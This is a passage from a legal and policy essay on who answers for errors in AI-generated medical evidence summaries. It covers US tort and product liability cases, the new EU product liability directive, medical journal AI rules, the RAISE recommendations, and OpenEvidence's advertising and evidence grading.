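The duty is still in force, though its enforcement is uncertain. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The *Notice of Vacatur* (2026), from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), confirms that the other provisions remain, and the court did not remove section 92.210. In July 2026, HHS ended liability for unintended discriminatory effects under a separate civil rights law, Title VI, whose enforcement procedures Section 1557 borrows. The announcement does not mention decision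 tools, but it suggests that the department will be less interested in a tool that harms one racial group by accident, which is how a summary tool would most likely discriminate.

### Licensing boards

A licensing board can discipline a doctor for careless use of AI even if no patient is hurt. In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license American doctors, adopted nonbinding guidance that leaves responsibility with the physician. Under this guidance, a doctor who uses AI should be ready to explain why she followed its advice, and should document her reasons if she departs from it.

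This position is clear and discourages doctors from using a tool as an excuse, but it gives them little guidance on how much checking is enough. Verifying every reference could take hours for a single answer. A board could more reasonably expect a doctor to check the claim on which the treatment depends, especially when the drug is unfamiliar or the patient has a condition that trials often exclude.

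### Telling patients

Doctors must tell patients about the risks and benefits of a treatment and the alternatives to it, but they have not traditionally had to say which references they consulted, such as UpToDate. Opponents of a special disclosure rule for AI argue that patients would soon ignore another routine notice, and that the notice could shift responsibility onto them, though they have no means of checking a summary.

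Supporters of disclosure reply that patients may reasonably care whether software shaped a recommendation, particularly if it read their records. Patients who know it was used can ask what information it was given about them, and they or their lawyers will know to look for that information if something goes wrong. The Federation's statement favours openness but warns against needless paperwork.

State laws differ on when patients must be told about AI use. A California law in force since 2025 requires a notice on AI-written clinical messages to patients unless a licensed professional has reviewed them, so it does not cover summaries that only the doctor reads. A 2025 Texas law goes further and requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations based on the patient's record. It probably does not cover questions about the literature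 that mention no patient.

It would have been much more useful for the kidney patient to know that the trial didn't include people with kidney disease like his than to know that his doctor had used an AI tool. Ordinary consent rules may already require doctors to disclose that gap in the trial, because a reasonable patient would want to know about it before taking the drug. His doctor could not have told him because the summary had left it out.

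## Whether developers are liable for wrong information

If a court finds that the kidney patient's doctor acted reasonably, the patient may turn to the developer whose tool left out the exclusion. His easiest route would be strict liability, which makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for the harm the product causes, even if the manufacturer took every care. Otherwise he must prove negligence, which means finding out how the company built and tested its system. But strict liability applies mainly to products, and American courts rarely extend it to services or published information. A summary may count as either. From 9 December 2026, EU law treats software as a product, but still not information itself.

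### The publisher cases

The leading American decision concerns a book, *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. According to LexPlug's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a brief for law students, the plaintiffs bought the book to help them pick wild mushrooms to eat. In 1988 they relied on its descriptions and became seriously ill. Putnam had bought and distributed the book but had not written or edited it.

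In 1991 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reasoned that a book's paper and print may be a product but its ideas are not, because product liability law is "geared to the tangible world" (quoted in Reutiman, 2012, *Defective Information*). The judges feared that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas. They also held that a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its books are accurate, so the plaintiffs' negligence claim also failed.

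In *Jones v. J.B. Lippincott Co* (1988), a nursing student sued a textbook publisher in the federal district court in Maryland. She had consulted its nursing textbook and treated her own constipation with a hydrogen peroxide enema, which injured her. Lippincott's editors had read the book for clarity and organisation and suggested expanding some subjects, but nobody at the company had written, researched or checked the section on constipation. The court found that Lippincott had not taken responsibility for that section and owed the student no duty over its content.

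Neither publisher was held liable for text that someone else had written. The Maryland court noted that a publisher would be liable for the work of its own employees, and that authors' liability was "not firmly defined". Its ruling did not decide the student's negligence claim against the textbook's author.

### The chart cases

Courts have treated one kind of printed information, charts for pilots, as a product. Jeppesen, which makes these charts from government data, argued that they were not products and lost that argument in four cases between 1981 and 1985. The errors in its charts closely resemble errors in AI evidence summaries.

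| Case | What was wrong with the chart | A comparable summary |
|---|---|---|
| *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) | The numbers were right, but the graphics gave a misleading impression | Correct figures with wording that suggests a wider group of patients |
| *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983) | It showed a full instrument landing system at an airport that had none | A false statement of fact |
| *Fluor v. Jeppesen* (1985) | It left out the highest hill near the airport | A missing exclusion |
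| *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) | It accurately reproduced a faulty government procedure | A faithful copy of an exaggerated abstract |

*Aetna* arose from a crash near Las Vegas that killed everyone on board. The trial judge found that the chart "radically departed" from Jeppesen's usual graphics and that the conflict between its drawings and its numbers made it defective. The Ninth Circuit agreed, although it accepted that the written information was completely correct. A summary of the heart drug trial that gives the right percentages for "adults with heart disease" misleads in much the same way.

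In *Saloomey*, the court stressed that Jeppesen mass-produced its charts and could treat the cost of accidents as a production cost, covered by insurance. The Maryland court in *Jones* gave another reason, that a chart resembles an instrument such as a compass, which is dangerous when defective. In *Winter*, the Ninth Circuit used the same comparison to distinguish charts from the mushroom guide, which it likened to a book on how to use a compass.

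Reutiman finds this distinction unconvincing. The mushroom pickers used the guide as pilots use a chart, to identify features of the natural world during a dangerous activity, and the information in a chart is no more tangible than that in a book. The criticism is fair, but *Winter* is still the decision other courts follow most widely, according to Bexis's (2023) survey of the fifty states' law on whether electronic data is a product.

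### Which cases fit a generated summary

To bring an AI evidence summary under the chart cases, the patient would have to defend five premises:

1. The developer produced the text, instead of passing on somebody else's.
2. The text works as a tool for a technical task and is not mainly an expression of ideas.
3. The developer supplies it on a large scale and can spread the cost of accidents.
4. The user has to rely on it.
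5. Strict liability would not cost the public much useful information.

His best point is that the developer's system, not the trial's researchers, wrote the sentence recommending the drug for all adults with heart disease. The researchers wrote only the report, so the company can't present itself as a distributor like Putnam. A publisher is responsible for its employees' writing because the text came from within the company, and that reason seems to apply here even though software is not an employee. But this point helps more with negligence than with strict liability, because the *Jones* court refused to apply strict liability to books regardless of who wrote them.

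Whether a summary is a tool depends on the question it answers. A clinician who asks for the highest safe dose for a patient with failing kidneys uses the answer much as a pilot uses a chart. If she asks whether doctors overprescribe a whole class of drugs, the answer is closer to an essay. The judges in *Winter* suggested that "software that fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might be a product. This supports a patient's claim, but they said it in passing, so it does not bind later courts. Reutiman also points out that software is even less tangible than a chart.

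The argument from scale is weaker. Books are mass-produced too, so scale alone can't explain why charts are products and books are not. The tool also writes each summary once for one reader, which makes the summary look like a consultant's letter and therefore a service. The patient can reply that the same software writes every summary, and that a custom-made object can still be a product.

The cases also differ in how much the user has to rely on the information. A pilot landing in cloud cannot look for a hill missing from the chart, but a clinician can usually check a summary against the trial report. Few readers do, but a court may still give weight to the fact that they could have. In an emergency, a clinician has little time to check, so their position is much closer to the pilot's.

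A developer facing liability for every error could make its tool decline more questions, including some whose answers would have helped patients. UpToDate Expert AI already declined 19% of the questions in the NYU Langone study. Reutiman replies that strict liability can also keep useful new products off the market, and that courts accept this drawback for other goods.

On balance, the chart cases fit better when a tool adds a scope error to a practical answer about treatment. But the *Jones* court called maps and charts a "narrow area", and a judge would have to extend it to cover these tools. Bexis notes that many product liability statutes cover only tangible things, so state law may prevent that extension.

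Some scholars think courts should stop asking whether information is tangible. An article in Lawfare argues that courts should look to the principles behind product liability instead, including in cases about text from language models. Reutiman would treat marketed information as a product and let judges limit liability by deciding when the seller owes a duty. Reutiman's approach would make the reasoning clearer but might not help patients much, since Reutiman expects judges to find no liability in most such cases.

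### The app and its words

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled on some of these issues in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued over the suicide of her son, who had become attached to characters on the chatbot app Character A.I. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech.

The judge separated the app's design from the ideas it expressed. The mother complained about what the characters said, but also that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. The judge held that the app was a product only for claims arising from design defects like these. She drew on an earlier Florida case in which a pedestrian sued Lyft over the distracting design of its app for drivers, not any idea in it. Courts elsewhere have disagreed.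 One California court found Facebook more like a service than a product, while another treated certain functions of social media platforms as comparable to physical goods.

Under this approach, the kidney patient should base his claim on the developer's design choices. The phrase "adults with heart disease" is content, but searching only abstracts, or building a system that never retrieves a trial's eligibility criteria, is a design choice. The distinction is hard to draw because almost any complaint about a sentence can be recast as a complaint about the system that produced it. In *Garcia*, the judge accepted that the harm came through conversations but reasoned that design defects had made those conversations possible. The same reasoning would help the patient.

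The judge was "not prepared to hold that the Character A.I. LLM's output is speech" at that stage. She found that the company had not explained why words a language model strings together are expressive. The free-speech organisation FIRE objects that courts have applied the First Amendment to each new communication technology as fully as to the printing press. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argues that model output should not count as speech because it lacks human intent and expressive purpose.

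The developer of a summary tool has a stronger case for protection than the maker of a companion app, because the tool's answers draw on human researchers' work and doctors have an interest in receiving medical information. That protection would not defeat every legal claim, since even in *Winter* the court assumed that the laws of negligence and misrepresentation can apply to ideas.

*Garcia* also affects companies that supply models to other developers. The judge let the claims against Google proceed on the theory that it had supplied a component of the app. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, worries about how far this reasoning could extend to companies whose language models others build into their products. The ruling is somewhat narrower than that, because the mother alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and tailored infrastructure,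 and the judge wrote that merely using similar technology Google had made public would not have been enough.

The ruling decided only that the mother had alleged enough to continue, and the parties settled before an appeal court could review it. A suit over medical advice may take the law further. The Florida patient who sued OpenAI, a pastor, alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He used the chatbot himself, so the case will not decide how liability works when a doctor uses the tool to advise a patient.

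### Negligence and the Alabama heart screening case

A negligence claim does not require a product. Section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an older work from the American Law Institute, covers a person who carelessly gives false information that leads to physical harm. It extends to harm to third parties whom that person should expect to be endangered when someone acts on the information. A patient whose doctor relies on a medical summary fits that description well. The patient would still have to show that the developer was careless and that the doctor's reliance was reasonable.

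The most relevant decision on medical software is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, which the Alabama Supreme Court issued in May 2023. Josh Sampson, 29, went to a clinic for a heart examination in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect eight months earlier, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it.

The clinic used a screening programme that it licensed from HeartWise. Clinic staff carried out up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into its software. The software labelled each result normal or abnormal. No independent doctor reviewed the report before HeartWise returned it. One of the clinic's doctors said that HeartWise never received the images from Sampson's heart ultrasound. The report listed the ultrasound data as normal. Sampson's mother said that a nurse practitioner told him he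 had a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died 17 days later from an inherited disease of the heart muscle.

His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. Under the licence, the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court used the licence to work out who had taken on which task. HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and having accurate protocols in its software, while the doctors were responsible for interpreting the tests, diagnosing the patient and referring him to a specialist.

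The widow's negligence claim against HeartWise failed because she had accused it of errors in tasks that were the doctors' responsibility. She had not alleged that it entered data wrongly or that its protocols were inaccurate, and she had no evidence of either. The court added that her complaint was about medical care, which a state malpractice statute governs, and both sides agreed that the statute did not cover HeartWise.

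*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that HeartWise "wasn't held liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors", but that is only part of the outcome. The court revived the widow's fraud claim against HeartWise over advertising on its website. There was enough evidence for a jury to find that the advertising had helped persuade Sampson to go to the clinic, but the court did not decide whether the advertising was false. The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors, because they had never asked the trial judge to dismiss those claims.

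The decision gives developers less protection than it first seems to, because HeartWise would have been responsible for an inaccurate protocol even though the doctors had the final say. A patient could argue that a summary tool's equivalent task is to report the evidence accurately, and that the tool failed at this by leaving out the kidney exclusion. He would need to support this argument with expert testimony.

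The widow's own cardiologist testified that HeartWise had built the programme for people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have used it on a man of 29. He blamed the clinic and expressly declined to criticise HeartWise. Similar testimony would weaken a claim against a developer if the patient's doctor had ignored a limit that the tool stated. It would matter less to the kidney patient's claim, because that patient's doctor never saw the limit.

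It would be harder for him to bring the same fraud claim. Sampson's family had looked at HeartWise's website before Sampson went to the clinic, but most patients never see advertising for the tools their doctors use.

### When the doctor is a learned intermediary

Makers of prescription drugs normally have to warn the doctor about risks, not the patient. American courts call the doctor a "learned intermediary" between the maker and the patient. The doctor knows the patient's history and can use professional judgment to weigh the risks, whereas a company could hardly explain every drug to every patient. A developer of AI summaries could argue that it also deals only with doctors and so owes patients no warning.

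Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer must still give a warning, but it can warn the doctor instead of the patient because the doctor weighs the risk for each patient. The Ninth Circuit limited this doctrine in *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.* (1968), where a man developed polio after taking a polio vaccine at a mass immunisation clinic. No doctor had weighed the risk for him individually, so the court held that the manufacturer had to make sure the warning reached the people taking the vaccine.

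The heart drug case involves a doctor, but the tool's answer did not include the fact on which her judgment depends. The developer might point to a general notice to check the sources. That notice appears with every answer, right or wrong, so it does not alert her that this one leaves out people with kidney disease. The doctrine therefore fits this case badly. It would fit much better if the tool had stated the exclusion beside its recommendation and the doctor had ignored it.

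The developer has a stronger argument on causation. If the doctor already knew that the drug was dangerous in kidney disease, a warning would have added nothing. If she never read warnings, a better one might not have changed her decision either. The patient would have to show that the doctor would have acted on a clear statement of the exclusion.

The doctrine may help the drug's manufacturer more. If the official label warned against use in severe kidney disease, the manufacturer had told doctors what they needed to know, and it would not normally be liable just because this doctor read a summary instead.

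The doctrine may also not apply to summary tools. Courts developed it for drugs and devices that doctors prescribe or use on patients, and a reference tool is neither. Even for devices, warning the doctor may not be enough. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court held that the maker of a surgical robot also had a duty to warn the hospital that bought it. A developer that connects its tool to a hospital's records could face a similar argument.

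### Disclaimers

OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed disclaim medical advice in their terms of use. These disclaimers may bind a doctor who accepted the terms, and they could affect how she, her hospital and the developer share a loss. The patient did not accept the terms and usually does not know they exist. A contract between two parties does not normally take away a third person's right to sue for an injury.

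Under section 18 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a disclaimer does not bar a valid claim for personal injury from a new product, even when the injured person is the buyer.

A disclaimer can affect a patient's case even if it does not bind him. HeartWise's licence was a contract between two businesses, and Sampson had not signed it, yet the court relied on it to decide which tasks HeartWise had undertaken. A developer could use its terms in the same way, to argue that it offered only a literature search and that no doctor could reasonably have treated the answer as advice. That argument is less convincing if the company advertises the same tool for high-stakes decisions. Even a tool offered only for literature searches has failed at its stated purpose if it misreports the literature.

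### Horseradish in an Austrian newspaper

European product liability rules date from a 1985 directive, which covers movable goods and electricity. In *KRONE-Verlag* (C-65/20), decided in 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether these rules apply to wrong health advice. A column in an Austrian newspaper recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction.

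The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product because the advice was a service, unrelated to the characteristics of the printed paper that carried it. The reader could still bring a fault-based claim under national law. The reasoning resembles that in *Winter*, although the court relied more on the difference between goods and services than on free speech.

If the newspaper had printed an AI evidence summary, a liability claim over the summary would probably have failed too. A summary tool is different because its software produces the wrong advice, while the newspaper only printed it. The 1985 Product Liability Directive does not mention software, so it was unclear whether the directive covered such tools.

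### The new EU directive

Directive 2024/2853 replaces those rules for products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Its definition of a product includes software, whether it runs on the user's device or over the internet. The recitals, which explain the directive's aims and help courts interpret it, give AI systems as an example of software and treat their developers as manufacturers. But under recital 13, information is not a product, so the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books.

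The directive's exclusion of information is probably best read as covering content that software merely stores or displays, but not a failure in how software works. A developer could argue that its summaries are information, but a summary, unlike an e-book, does not exist until the tool searches, selects and writes. If every sentence from a language model counted as information, the directive's inclusion of AI systems would mean little for systems that produce only text. The exclusion more plausibly applies when the tool accurately repeats a mistake in a journal article, because the fault then lies in the article. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on this.

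If the tool is a product, the patient must prove that it was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the maker presents the product, how people can be expected to use it and whether it continues to learn. A tool that its maker promotes to doctors for treatment decisions should therefore meet a higher standard than a general search engine. According to the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

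Outsiders have difficulty proving that an AI system is defective. The directive helps by allowing the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, if the patient presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible. In the heart drug case, this could include the saved answer, the passages the system retrieved, the model version and the results of internal tests. Such an order is of little use for records the developer never kept.

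The directive also requires courts to presume some facts unless the developer disproves them:

- The product was defective if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- The defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
- Either or both are true if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure and the patient shows that they are likely.

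A developer that sold its tool as a literature service when it should have certified it as a medical device could face a presumption that the tool was defective. Otherwise, the patient would probably argue that the tool's complexity makes a defect too hard to prove. He could show that the summary left out a central exclusion and that dangerous potassium levels are the harm one would expect from that omission. The developer could answer that no tool is perfect and that doctors know this. The main uncertainty is how many scope errors a user must expect from a tool that is safe enough, and the directive sets no figure.

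The doctor's part in the injury protects the developer less than it would in America. Under the directive, a third party's act or omission does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when a defect also contributed to the harm. The developer would have to compensate the patient in full and could then seek a contribution from the doctor under national law. The developer's terms of use cannot exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. If the defect came from another company's language model, the patient may be able to sue that company too.

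A developer can escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may keep or introduce some exceptions to this defence. The defence seems weak for scope errors because researchers have measured them in language models since at least 2025. Injured patients can still bring claims based on fault under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make such claims easier in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

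Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, a patient cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, though judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. Tools already on the market remain under the 1985 rules at first. Under the recitals, however, software counts as newly placed on the market when an update substantially modifies it, and developers of summary tools often replace the underlying model. A patient's rights may therefore depend on whether his doctor used the tool before or after such an update, so developers have another reason to record which version produced each answer.

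## What medical publishing norms require of a summary

Medical journals make named people responsible for a text before it is published and correct it publicly if it proves wrong, whereas courts deal with a misleading summary after it has injured someone. Journal norms are not law, but they establish who is responsible for a published claim about a treatment, which nobody has settled for AI evidence summaries.

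### How a review earns trust

Suppose a team publishes a systematic review of the invented heart drug. The authors sign it and declare their interests, such as consulting fees from the drug's manufacturer. They report the databases, search terms and search date, so another team can repeat the search and readers can see which trials appeared too late to be included. They rate the certainty of the evidence separately for each outcome, perhaps high for heart attacks and low for potassium problems. Outside experts read the draft. If someone later notices that the authors overlooked the exclusion of people with severe kidney disease, the journal attaches a correction, or retracts the article if the findings no longer hold.

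Peer review lets many errors through. The journals in which Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee found so many generalised claims all use it. Still, a reader who spots a mistake knows whom to tell, and the authors and editors are expected to respond.

An AI evidence summary has only some of these features. The table uses OpenEvidence as the example. Philip and Kurian note that OpenEvidence's information is not peer-reviewed, and they describe an email service that alerts users to updates on questions they have already asked.

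| Feature | Systematic review | OpenEvidence answer |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Named people who answer for the text | None named |
| Interests | A declaration by each author | An advertising policy on the company's website |
| Search | Databases, search terms and date | A list of references, which may differ when someone repeats the question |
| Certainty | A rating for each outcome | A letter grade, since July 2026 |
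| Peer review | Before publication | None |
| Correction | A public notice attached to the article | Email alerts about earlier questions |

The articles an answer cites often have most of the features in the middle column. But the peer reviewers of the heart drug trial approved a report about people without severe kidney disease, and they never saw the sentence that extended the findings to everyone with heart disease.

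### The editors' rules on AI

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which added a section on AI in January 2026. According to ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, a chatbot cannot be an author because it cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. The people who submit the work are responsible for whatever the chatbot wrote. They must disclose that they used it and may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source.

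The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, took the same position earlier. It added that AI tools are not legal entities, so they cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright (COPE, 2023).

The World Association of Medical Editors comes closest to a rule against scope errors. *Chatbots, Generative AI, and Scholarly Manuscripts* (Zielinski, Winker and colleagues, 2023), written on its behalf, says authors must make sure "the cited sources support the chatbot's statements" and look for opposing views that the chatbot left out. Authors who use a chatbot to produce results should report the full prompt, the time and date, and the version of the tool.

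A doctor who copied the heart drug summary into a review article would therefore have to check it against the trial report. If she prescribed the drug based on the same summary, no editors' rule would require her to check it, even though a patient's safety would depend on its accuracy.

The editors' rules hold the humans who submit a work responsible for it, because an author must be able to answer for the work and software can't. This is enough for a manuscript, but nobody submits a summary that a tool writes for one doctor. The developer's staff built the system but didn't see the text, the doctor read the text but didn't write it, and the journal published only the source. The rules provide no way to decide which of them should answer for the summary.

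ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* makes editors responsible for content that the journal itself produces with AI, such as podcasts, educational questions and patient summaries. If the journal used AI to write a patient summary of the heart drug trial, its editors would have to make sure the summary was accurate. They would have no such duty for a summary of the same article that another company's tool produced for a doctor.

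Publishing norms are relevant to AI-generated summaries because a system that answers tens of millions of questions a month can repeat an error to as many doctors as a bad article would reach. A librarian answering a doctor's question over the phone doesn't work at that scale, so the same norms aren't needed there. Peer review can't be applied to the summaries, because each text is new and the doctor wants it within seconds. Several other norms could apply, since they concern the system more than the individual text. A developer could declare its interests, state when and where the system searched, record the version, and commit to correcting mistakes.

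### What RAISE asks of users and developers

People who produce systematic reviews have gone further than journal editors by also making demands of developers. Their recommendations, known as RAISE, began with an online survey that drew 164 responses, according to Thomas and Hair in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*. The group posted a first version of the recommendations in September 2024 and expanded it into three papers in 2025.

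Flemyng and colleagues (2025) present a joint position statement from Cochrane, a network best known for its systematic reviews of health care, and three similar organisations. All four support the aims of RAISE, but most of the statement's writers also helped write RAISE, so the endorsement isn't independent.

Under the joint position, authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review, but they remain responsible for the result and for the decision to use it. They must declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgment, for example about which studies qualify, how certain the evidence is, or how to describe its strength. They should report the tool's name, version and date of use, the reasons for trusting it, its limits, and any interest they have in it. Cochrane also updated its own conflict-of-interest policy in March 2026 to cover AI-related interests (*Author Digest,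 March 2026*).

Flemyng and colleagues ask developers to publish three things:

1. how the tool works, and its terms and conditions;
2. evaluations of the tool, with full details of the data behind them;
3. the tool's strengths and limits, including possible biases.

RAISE also includes a framework for deciding whether to use a particular tool. In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz divide it into five areas: the tool's purpose, the data used to train and test it, its validation, whether the team can use it well, and its transparency and legal terms. They advise review teams to consider rejecting a tool if nobody has published a validation in a relevant context, if its performance claims rest only on the developer's own tests, or if nobody can audit its output.

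Thomas and Hair distinguish tasks that need validation in advance, such as screening studies and judging their quality, from text drafting, where a person must check that the output is correct. An AI evidence summary involves both kinds of task, but the clinician sees only the finished text, so any human check is left to her. One of their slides reads "Summarisation is not synthesis", a fair warning against treating a few cited paragraphs as a review.

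RAISE is voluntary, and it is written for people who produce reviews, not for doctors looking up a drug. A developer could also say that it supplies a search tool and doesn't claim to do evidence synthesis. But Cochrane has some influence over developers who want its approval. When Cochrane scored AI tools for a study of review methods, alignment with RAISE was one of two criteria that counted double.

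### Edited references and live generation

UpToDate shows that an online reference can follow most of the publishing norms. It names its authors and their interests. It also describes its peer and expert review process, according to a library guide from Quinnipiac University.

If an UpToDate article recommended the heart drug for all adults with heart disease, a kidney specialist could write to the editors, who could fix the sentence once for every later reader. Correcting a live answer is harder because the system writes each answer afresh. The developer would have to change how the system searches or writes, then check that the change hadn't introduced errors elsewhere.

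Editing takes time, however, and no editorial team can cover every question. OpenEvidence (2026) points out that formal graded reviews exist "for only a fraction of the questions clinicians face in practice". Live generation can cover the rest, though it isn't necessarily more up to date. The Quinnipiac librarians relay what they call anecdotal reports from professors that OpenEvidence misses some newer articles and drugs.

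UpToDate Expert AI combines the two models. Named physicians take responsibility for the articles but not for each answer the system writes from them, so an answer can still introduce a scope error. A doctor can check the answer more easily, though, because she can compare it with a signed article instead of dozens of trial reports.

### When a source is retracted after the answer

In its January 2026 revision, ICMJE directs journals to the 2025 retraction guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics. A retracted article normally stays online with a notice, so anyone who returns to it learns that it is unreliable. Journals don't normally notify people who have already read it. In that respect, an AI evidence summary is no worse than a printed article that a doctor has kept.

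A developer could reach readers better than a journal could, because it knows who asked. OpenEvidence verifies its users and can email them about earlier questions, but that ability doesn't by itself oblige it to warn doctors. Philip and Kurian don't explain what counts as an update, or whether a retraction triggers an alert.

OpenEvidence reports 42 million questions a month. At that rate, an article cited in only one answer in 100,000 would appear in 420 answers a month, which software could manage but an editor working by hand could not. To warn the doctors who received those answers of a retraction, the company would have to keep each answer with its references and regularly check the references against a list of retractions. An alert might still come too late for a patient who had already taken the drug, and a summary pasted into the patient's record would carry no notice of the retraction.

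Errors that the tool introduces are harder to deal with because the journal has nothing to retract, so no outside event would prompt an alert. The developer would have to find the mistake or learn of it from a user.

### Answers funded by drug advertising

Advertising, mostly by drug makers, had raised OpenEvidence's annualized revenue above $100 million by February 2026, according to MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence's $12B Valuation?* (2026). Chief executive Daniel Nadler told MedCity that an advertisement appears during the few seconds it takes to prepare an answer and then disappears. Under its privacy policy, the company can use records of the topics a clinician views to match advertisements to her specialty and interests.

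In its advertising policy, OpenEvidence (2024) promises an "impenetrable separation" between advertisements and answers. It says that separate systems handle the two and that advertisers cannot influence the answers. This may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it from the policy. What a doctor reads can also affect which advertisements she sees, so the separation works in only one direction.

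Medical journals and OpenEvidence both sell drug advertising, but they differ in where the advertisements may appear. ICMJE considers it best practice not to sell advertisements for placement next to editorial content about the same product. OpenEvidence's policy allows "contextual advertising", which usually means advertisements matched to the content around them, and native advertisements, which resemble that content in form. The company promises to mark all of them clearly, but does not disclose in the policy how often either kind appears.

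A doctor who asks about the heart drug might therefore see an advertisement for it, followed by a summary that omits the kidney exclusion. Even if the manufacturer had no influence on the summary, the advertisement could make her less likely to look for reasons not to prescribe the drug.

Supporters and critics largely agree about why drug companies pay. Michael Robinson told MedCity that OpenEvidence, in which his firm invested, offers "more precise targeting than other channels". In *Are Physicians Easy Prey?*, Ziegelstein (2026) sees the problem as this same opportunity to influence a doctor at the moment of care. His publisher, EBSCO, sells a competing reference, DynaMed, so it also has an interest in the argument.

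Nadler said in May 2026 that OpenEvidence was developing an ad-free version for large health systems. In July, the systems that had connected the tool to their records were still using the version with ads, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*.

### Journals that license content but not its summaries

OpenEvidence has agreements with several major publishers. In March 2026, Wiley announced on Business Wire that it would license Cochrane's systematic reviews and more than 400 journals and books to OpenEvidence. Springer Nature later agreed to let the tool retrieve and cite its articles, with credit to authors and links to the originals, according to Research Information's *Springer Nature content integrated into OpenEvidence under new agreement*.

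In these announcements, the publishers explain what the tool may use, but not who will check whether its answers report the articles accurately. Cochrane's chief executive, Karla Soares-Weiser, hoped the partnership would help ensure that AI outputs "are based on the best possible evidence", but a summary can be based on excellent evidence and still overstate it. Cochrane also didn't mention RAISE, although it had called on developers to follow those recommendations only months earlier. The contracts aren't public and may contain stricter terms.

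These agreements probably improve the answers, since a system with access to full articles is less likely to miss a trial's exclusions. But the citation also lends the journal's reputation to a sentence its editors never saw.

Licences also affect which evidence the tool can use. Nobes, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual*, ask how anyone can be confident that the summaries represent all the evidence when OpenEvidence doesn't have access to every journal. They also ask whether ranking guidelines and large trials first would undervalue studies of routine care. They write for Open Pharma, which promotes the communication of research sponsored by drug companies, so they have a stake in how visible that research is. Their first question still matters to doctors, because a missing journal could contain the only study of the drug in people with kidney disease, and the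 doctor wouldn't know it was missing.

### EvidenceGrade and the AMA's policy

OpenEvidence's EvidenceGrade is an attempt to apply one of the publishing norms, graded certainty, to live answers. Nadler told Fierce Healthcare that the system first checks whether a question is suitable for grading. It then scores the retrieved papers for quality, certainty and relevance, taking into account their design, how consistent and precise their results are, and how directly they apply to the question.

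| Grade | Basis |
|---|---|
| A | The best achievable designs for the question, such as randomised trials, rigorous systematic reviews or well-conducted prospective cohorts, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Appropriate designs with notable limits, such as modest samples or indirect measures of benefit |
| C | Narrative reviews, expert opinion, or stronger designs with several serious limits |
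| D | Case reports, laboratory work or reasoning from biological mechanisms |
| U | No grade possible |

The letters don't correspond to GRADE's four levels, even though the feature builds on that system. Under GRADE, cohort studies normally start at low certainty, but here a good one can support an A. A strong recommendation can also earn an A, whereas GRADE separates the strength of a recommendation from the certainty of the evidence. Guideline panels sometimes make strong recommendations on weak evidence, for instance when a treatment might save a life and has few risks.

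iatroX's *EvidenceGrade vs GRADE*, from a competitor, lists weaknesses that it says OpenEvidence has acknowledged. The search may miss relevant studies, particularly negative ones. The system may count several papers about the same patients as independent evidence. And one answer may combine claims about diagnosis, treatment and safety, each of which a GRADE panel would assess separately. OpenEvidence itself calls the feature a "starting point" and a complement to traditional reviews.

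A grade could even make a scope error more convincing. The heart drug trial was large and randomised, so an answer based on it might deserve an A for the patients it studied. A doctor who saw that A beside "adults with heart disease" could assume it applied to all such adults. If her question mentioned severe kidney disease, the system might lower the grade because the evidence was indirect, but a general question would not trigger a lower grade.

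In June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy on evidence in clinical AI tools. Henry (2026) reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that the AMA will promote transparency about such tools, which may include the grading of evidence and its sources. It will also work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for attributing, evaluating and validating evidence. The policy commits the AMA to developing standards, but doctors can't yet hold a tool to them.

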